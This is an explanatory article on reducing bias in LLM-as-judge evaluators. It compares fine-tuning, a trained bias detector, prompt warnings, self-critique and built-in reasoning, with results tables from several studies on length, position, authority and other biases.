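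Each version would need several training runs because BSR could differ between runs by several times the sampling error. With about 3,200 correct verdicts to test, the sampling error on a BSR of 11% is only about one percentage point either way.

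## Testing whether a debiased judge beats cheaper fixes on new biases

Fine-tuning can make a judge resist the biases in its training data without protecting it from others, and a better prompt might reduce bias as much at lower cost. Bias-aware training cut the BSR of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, but Zhou and colleagues measured this on the twelve biases they had trained against and didn't try warning the original model about them. A stricter test would include newer models, clean data, biases absent from training, and a comparison with prompting at a similar cost.

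### What the test should include

An evaluator can test a judge on a new bias by leaving that bias out of the training data. The training pairs might cover length and formatting, while the test pairs contain invented citations. The better answer should have the citations in half of the test pairs, so that the test also detects a bias against citations.

The test also needs clean pairs, without any added feature, because a fix can overturn verdicts that were right. Let π be the share of real items with a misleading feature, *g* the accuracy gained on them, and *l* the accuracy lost on the rest. The fix improves overall accuracy only if:

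$$\pi g > (1-\pi)\,l$$

A fix that gains 10 points on misleading pairs and loses 1 point on clean ones is worthwhile only if more than one pair in eleven is misleading. Human labels from random audits can supply the clean pairs.

Testing on newer models' answers is useful because a judge may have learned to spot only the mistakes that older models make. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) split nine models into two groups by how many competition mathematics problems they solved on one attempt. The weaker group, mostly older models, solved 17% to 26%, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both. Each pair the judges compared contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

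Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on the stronger models' answers recovered up to 7.6 points, so outdated training data caused part of the drop. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of good and bad judgments, produced the largest gains, while supervised fine-tuning helped little. The retrained judges still did about as well on the weaker models' answers.

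Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, so the test questions should be new too. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, not bias, so the drop for a debiased judge could be larger or smaller.

The comparison with prompting should count model calls. A warning in the prompt adds none. If a second model checks the verdict and the judge then reconsiders it, that adds two calls, so the fair alternative is a judge that checks and reconsiders its own verdict.

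### A detector trained on four biases

The Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD) is a separate fine-tuned model that leaves the judge unchanged. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, designed it to work with closed models as well as open ones. It works as follows:

1. The judge gives its verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of the biases. It writes an analysis that ends with "yes" or "no".
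3. If the detector finds no bias, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The detector checks the new verdict, and the process repeats until it finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

The training data cover length, position, bandwagon and sentiment biases. For length, the researchers shortened the correct solution to a mathematics problem to its final number, leaving about 2 tokens compared with 139 for the wrong solution. For sentiment, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the options of science questions so that the right one sounded sad or frustrated and the wrong ones sounded cheerful. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right without the biasing feature but wrong with it.

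A reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the researchers kept only the analyses that reached the correct conclusion. They used these 1,669 examples to fine-tune detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average improvement from the 8-billion-parameter detector across eight judges, mostly from 2024.

| Bias | Accuracy gained | Consistency gained |
|---|---|---|
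| Length | 37.2 points | 26.2 points |
| Position | not included | 7.2 points |
| Bandwagon | 9.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Sentiment | 8.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Average | 18.5 points | 10.9 points |

*Consistency here is the share of items the judge gets right both with and without the feature.*

The length test accounts for two thirds of the average gain in accuracy. GPT-4o judged 92.0% of pairs correctly when the solutions were full length, and 71.6% when the correct solutions had their working removed. The detector raised accuracy back to 91.2%, which is about the level expected if the bias were removed.

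Llama-3.1-8B's improvement was suspiciously large. It was right on 47.4% of the full-length pairs and 20.2% of the shortened ones, but the detector raised its accuracy on the shortened pairs to 92.0%. Removing a length bias can't raise a judge so far above its normal accuracy, so the detector must have solved many of the problems itself or learned that the short answer was usually right.

When Yang, Bao and colleagues trained the detector to answer only "yes" or "no", it did learn that kind of shortcut, and its accuracy fell to zero on a set where the longer answer was always correct. The version that wrote out its reasoning remained accurate. The reasoning also helped the judge. On the length test, telling GPT-4o only whether its verdict was biased raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4%, while giving it the full analysis raised it to 91.2%.

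False alarms could be a problem on clean data. In a test where half of the verdicts were biased, the detector caught 78% of the biased verdicts and flagged about 14% of the rest. If only 5% of verdicts were biased, nearly four in five of its flags would be false alarms. The damage could be small, because the judge can ignore a false alarm and some of the flagged verdicts may be wrong for other reasons, but the study doesn't report how the detector affects accuracy on clean pairs.

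Yang, Bao and colleagues also compared the detector with a prompt telling the judge to avoid specific biases. On the length test, the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%. On the other three biases, the detector beat the prompt by 4 to 6 points. But the comparison used only one judge, and with the prompt, that judge had no chance to reconsider its answer.

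The detector worked on new subject matter. Trained on length bias using only mathematics problems, it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%. This result does not show whether the detector could recognize a new kind of bias.

### The detector on new biases and newer judges

*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, an October 2026 study, tests the same 8-billion-parameter detector on three biases it was not trained on: authority, assertiveness and formatting. The judges are Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. Llama 3.3-70B wrote the test pairs, adding the biasing feature to the wrong answer and making the right one plain or hesitant. Each bias has 500 items.

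The study compares the detector with two methods that need no training. A bias warning, added to the judge's prompt, describes the bias and tells the judge to disregard it. In self-critique, the judge gives a verdict, analyses it for bias, and decides again. The detector and the judge get the same instructions for writing the analysis, and both get a definition of the bias.

| Bias | No fix | Detector | Warning | Self-critique |
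|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 94.8% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Position | 83.7% | 72.9% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Bandwagon | 91.3% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Sentiment | 83.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Authority (new) | 67.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Assertiveness (new) | 94.7% | 94.0% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Formatting (new) | 94.7% | 92.5% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

*Averages over the three judges, calculated from the published results. The position row gives position consistency and the others give accuracy.*

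On the new biases, the detector made results worse in five of nine combinations of judge and bias, left one unchanged and improved three. All three improvements were on authority bias, where it gained 2.4 to 10.8 points. The losses were 1.0 to 2.6 points, so results improved by an average of 1.2 points across the nine combinations. Counting failures therefore understates how well the detector did, although an evaluator couldn't have known in advance which new bias it would help with.

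The results for position bias are more damaging, because the detector was trained on that bias. The detector lowered the consistency of all three judges, from 87.4% to 82.0% for Claude, from 80.0% to 76.2% for gpt-oss and from 83.7% to 60.4% for Gemma.

The 2025 study's different definition of consistency, which counts only pairs that the judge got right in both orders, doesn't explain the reversal. Going by the study's figures, GPT-4o chose the same answer in both orders on about 76% of pairs without the detector and 91% with it. The reversal may occur because the detector receives only one order at a time and has to predict whether the verdict would change in the other. If its output leads the judge to revise in one order but not the other, it creates a new inconsistency. It is unclear why this would affect the newer judges so much more.

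A newer judge may also need the detector less. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76.0% of the time on the length test without the detector and 96.4% with it. In a separate study, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 94.0% of the time without any fix, which is most of the same improvement. This comparison is approximate, since the studies' prompts or scoring may differ.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* acknowledges that retraining the detector on the three new biases would probably improve it. Retraining would require new labelled examples for each bias, whereas a prompt requires only a description.

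### How well warnings and self-critique work

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss on position, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. On average across all 21, self-critique added 4.6 points, the warning 3.4 and the detector 0.5. Gemma, the weakest judge, gained the most from self-critique, including 15.2 points on length.

The warning's average gain depends heavily on authority bias. On that bias, the warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, compared with 84.4% for self-critique, and it was also the best method for the other two judges. On the remaining biases, it raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average and made results slightly worse in 7 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias.

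Self-critique corrected 28 of the 106 authority pairs that Claude initially got wrong, while the warning corrected 62. The critiques show why self-critique often failed. For a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, Claude chose an answer that cited the paper as documenting a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude recognized that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The instruction to report bias only when there was clear evidence may have contributed to these failures.

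The test pairs also give the warning an advantage. The warning was not to penalize an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure, and in every authority pair the right answer was the one without added citations. A judge that always picked the more casual answer would have scored 100%.

In these tests, the self-critique prompt usually names the bias to look for, but an evaluator often won't know which one to name. The researchers therefore asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias" without naming one. This gained 1.8 points on average over the seven biases, compared with 3.1 when the prompt named the bias. Listing all seven without saying which applied gained 2.1 points. The researchers call a general critique nearly as effective, but its average gain was about two fifths smaller.

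Differences of about a point mean little. Claude's position consistency was 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6% in three parts of the study that used nearly the same self-critique, a spread of 1.4 points. The detector's losses on assertiveness, 1.0 and 1.2 points, are smaller than that.

Some of the improvement from self-critique may come from the extra reasoning rather than from checking for bias. The standard prompt told the judge to give its verdict without an explanation, while self-critique made it write an analysis and decide again. A control that asked the judge to recheck its answer without mentioning bias would separate the two effects.

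All the new test pairs come from factual questions or elementary mathematics, so each has a clear right answer. The judge can discover that a cited claim is false, but it has no such check when it compares two short stories. The study also has no clean pairs for the new biases, so it can't show how many of the original errors were due to bias or how often each method would make an ordinary verdict worse.

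### Reasoning as a cheap fix for small judges

Turning on built-in reasoning may be the first thing to try for small judges. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench with several changes to the prompt. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Change | Accuracy gained | Computation |
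|---|---|---|
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 points | 8.2 times |
| A written rubric | 4.9 points | 1.3 times |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 points | 1.4 times |
| Built-in reasoning | 10.5 points | 1.8 times |

*Computation is relative to a plain prompt without reasoning. The reference answer's figure leaves out the cost of writing it.*

Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to irrelevant features. With reasoning, the judge kept the same verdict 91.3% of the time when the answers switched places, up from 83.4%, and 83.5% of the time when the worse answer was made longer, up from 73.9%. On safety questions, a rubric led to higher accuracy than reasoning did (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because it spelled out when a model should refuse.

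Reasoning may not help a very small model. Even with reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge was right on less than half of the safety questions and difficult conversations, which is worse than guessing. A fine-tuned small judge should have to beat the same model without fine-tuning but with reasoning turned on. If it is compared only with the plain prompt, a gain that reasoning alone could have produced could be attributed to fine-tuning.

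### Prompt strategies on ordinary and misleading pairs

A prompt that improves agreement with people doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Soumik's April 2026 study compared nine strategies with five judges, and the main results cover these:

- **Short prompt.** The judge gives a verdict with brief reasoning. This is the baseline.
- **Order swapping.** The judge compares the answers in both orders, and the result is a tie if its verdicts differ.
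- **Rubric.** The judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before it chooses.
- **Step-by-step analysis.** The judge works through the comparison before it chooses.
- **Combined prompt.** The judge uses the rubric and the step-by-step analysis together, in both orders.

The table shows agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and accuracy on 200 pairs from LLMBar, the set with superficially appealing wrong answers.

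| Judge | MT-Bench, short | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, short | LLMBar, swapped | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |

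The largest gain on MT-Bench was 11.5 points, for Claude Sonnet 4 with the combined prompt. Only five of the twenty combinations of judge and strategy produced significant gains: the combined prompt for Claude, Flash and Llama, step-by-step analysis for Claude, and order swapping for Flash. Three of the five remained significant after correcting for the twenty tests. No strategy significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, though the study could have missed gains below 4 or 5 points.

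Part of Flash's improvement probably came from declaring more ties. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Flash did so for 4% with the short prompt and 16% with the combined one. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because Claude declared fewer with the combined prompt.

Bias did not fall along with the disagreements. On Soumik's scale, where 0 means no preference, the combined prompt moved Claude's length score from −0.12 to 0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to 0.28. It also raised Claude's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis alone lowered the formatting scores of Claude to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60, but it made GPT-4o favour longer answers, with a length score of 0.26.

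On LLMBar, order swapping significantly reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, by 6.5 to 11.1 points. Swapping records a tie when a judge's two verdicts differ. LLMBar has no ties, so each of these counted as wrong, even if the first verdict had been right. Accuracy fell because swapping turned uncertain verdicts into ties, not because the judges became more biased. An evaluator who sent those pairs to a human reviewer would avoid the loss.

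Cost can also affect which judge to choose. Flash with the combined prompt cost about $0.001 per comparison and agreed with people 71.0% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the same prompt cost about $0.015 and agreed 69.5% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the advice for each model matters less now than the finding that no strategy worked for all five.

### When to fine-tune and when to prompt

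Fine-tuning makes most sense for a small or local judge. Zhou and colleagues reduced BSR in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the prompt warning in the 2025 detector study barely helped even a 70-billion-parameter judge. But self-critique worked well for Gemma 4 26B, so an evaluator with a judge of that size should try it before collecting training data.

A high volume of verdicts also favours fine-tuning. A debiased judge needs one call per verdict and self-critique needs three, so the cost of training matters less as volume grows. The detector doesn't offer this saving, because it added about 6.6 seconds per item on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) and the judge still had to reconsider its verdict.

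The detector is better suited to biases that are known and stable. It improved all nine combinations of judge and bias for length, bandwagon and sentiment, which were in its training, but only three of nine for the new biases. Training on a bias doesn't guarantee improvement, since the detector failed on position bias despite being trained on it. Evaluators who keep adding new models to a comparison will also have to retrain, because Singh and colleagues found losses on stronger models' answers.

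Prompting is the better choice for a strong judge, a closed model or a bias discovered after deployment. An evaluator who knows that invented citations sway the judge can add a warning to the prompt, which costs almost nothing and did best in the October 2026 test. Self-critique was more reliable for most other biases in that test. The evaluator should still run either method on clean pairs and on pairs where the better answer has the feature that sways the judge, because neither method has passed that part of the test.
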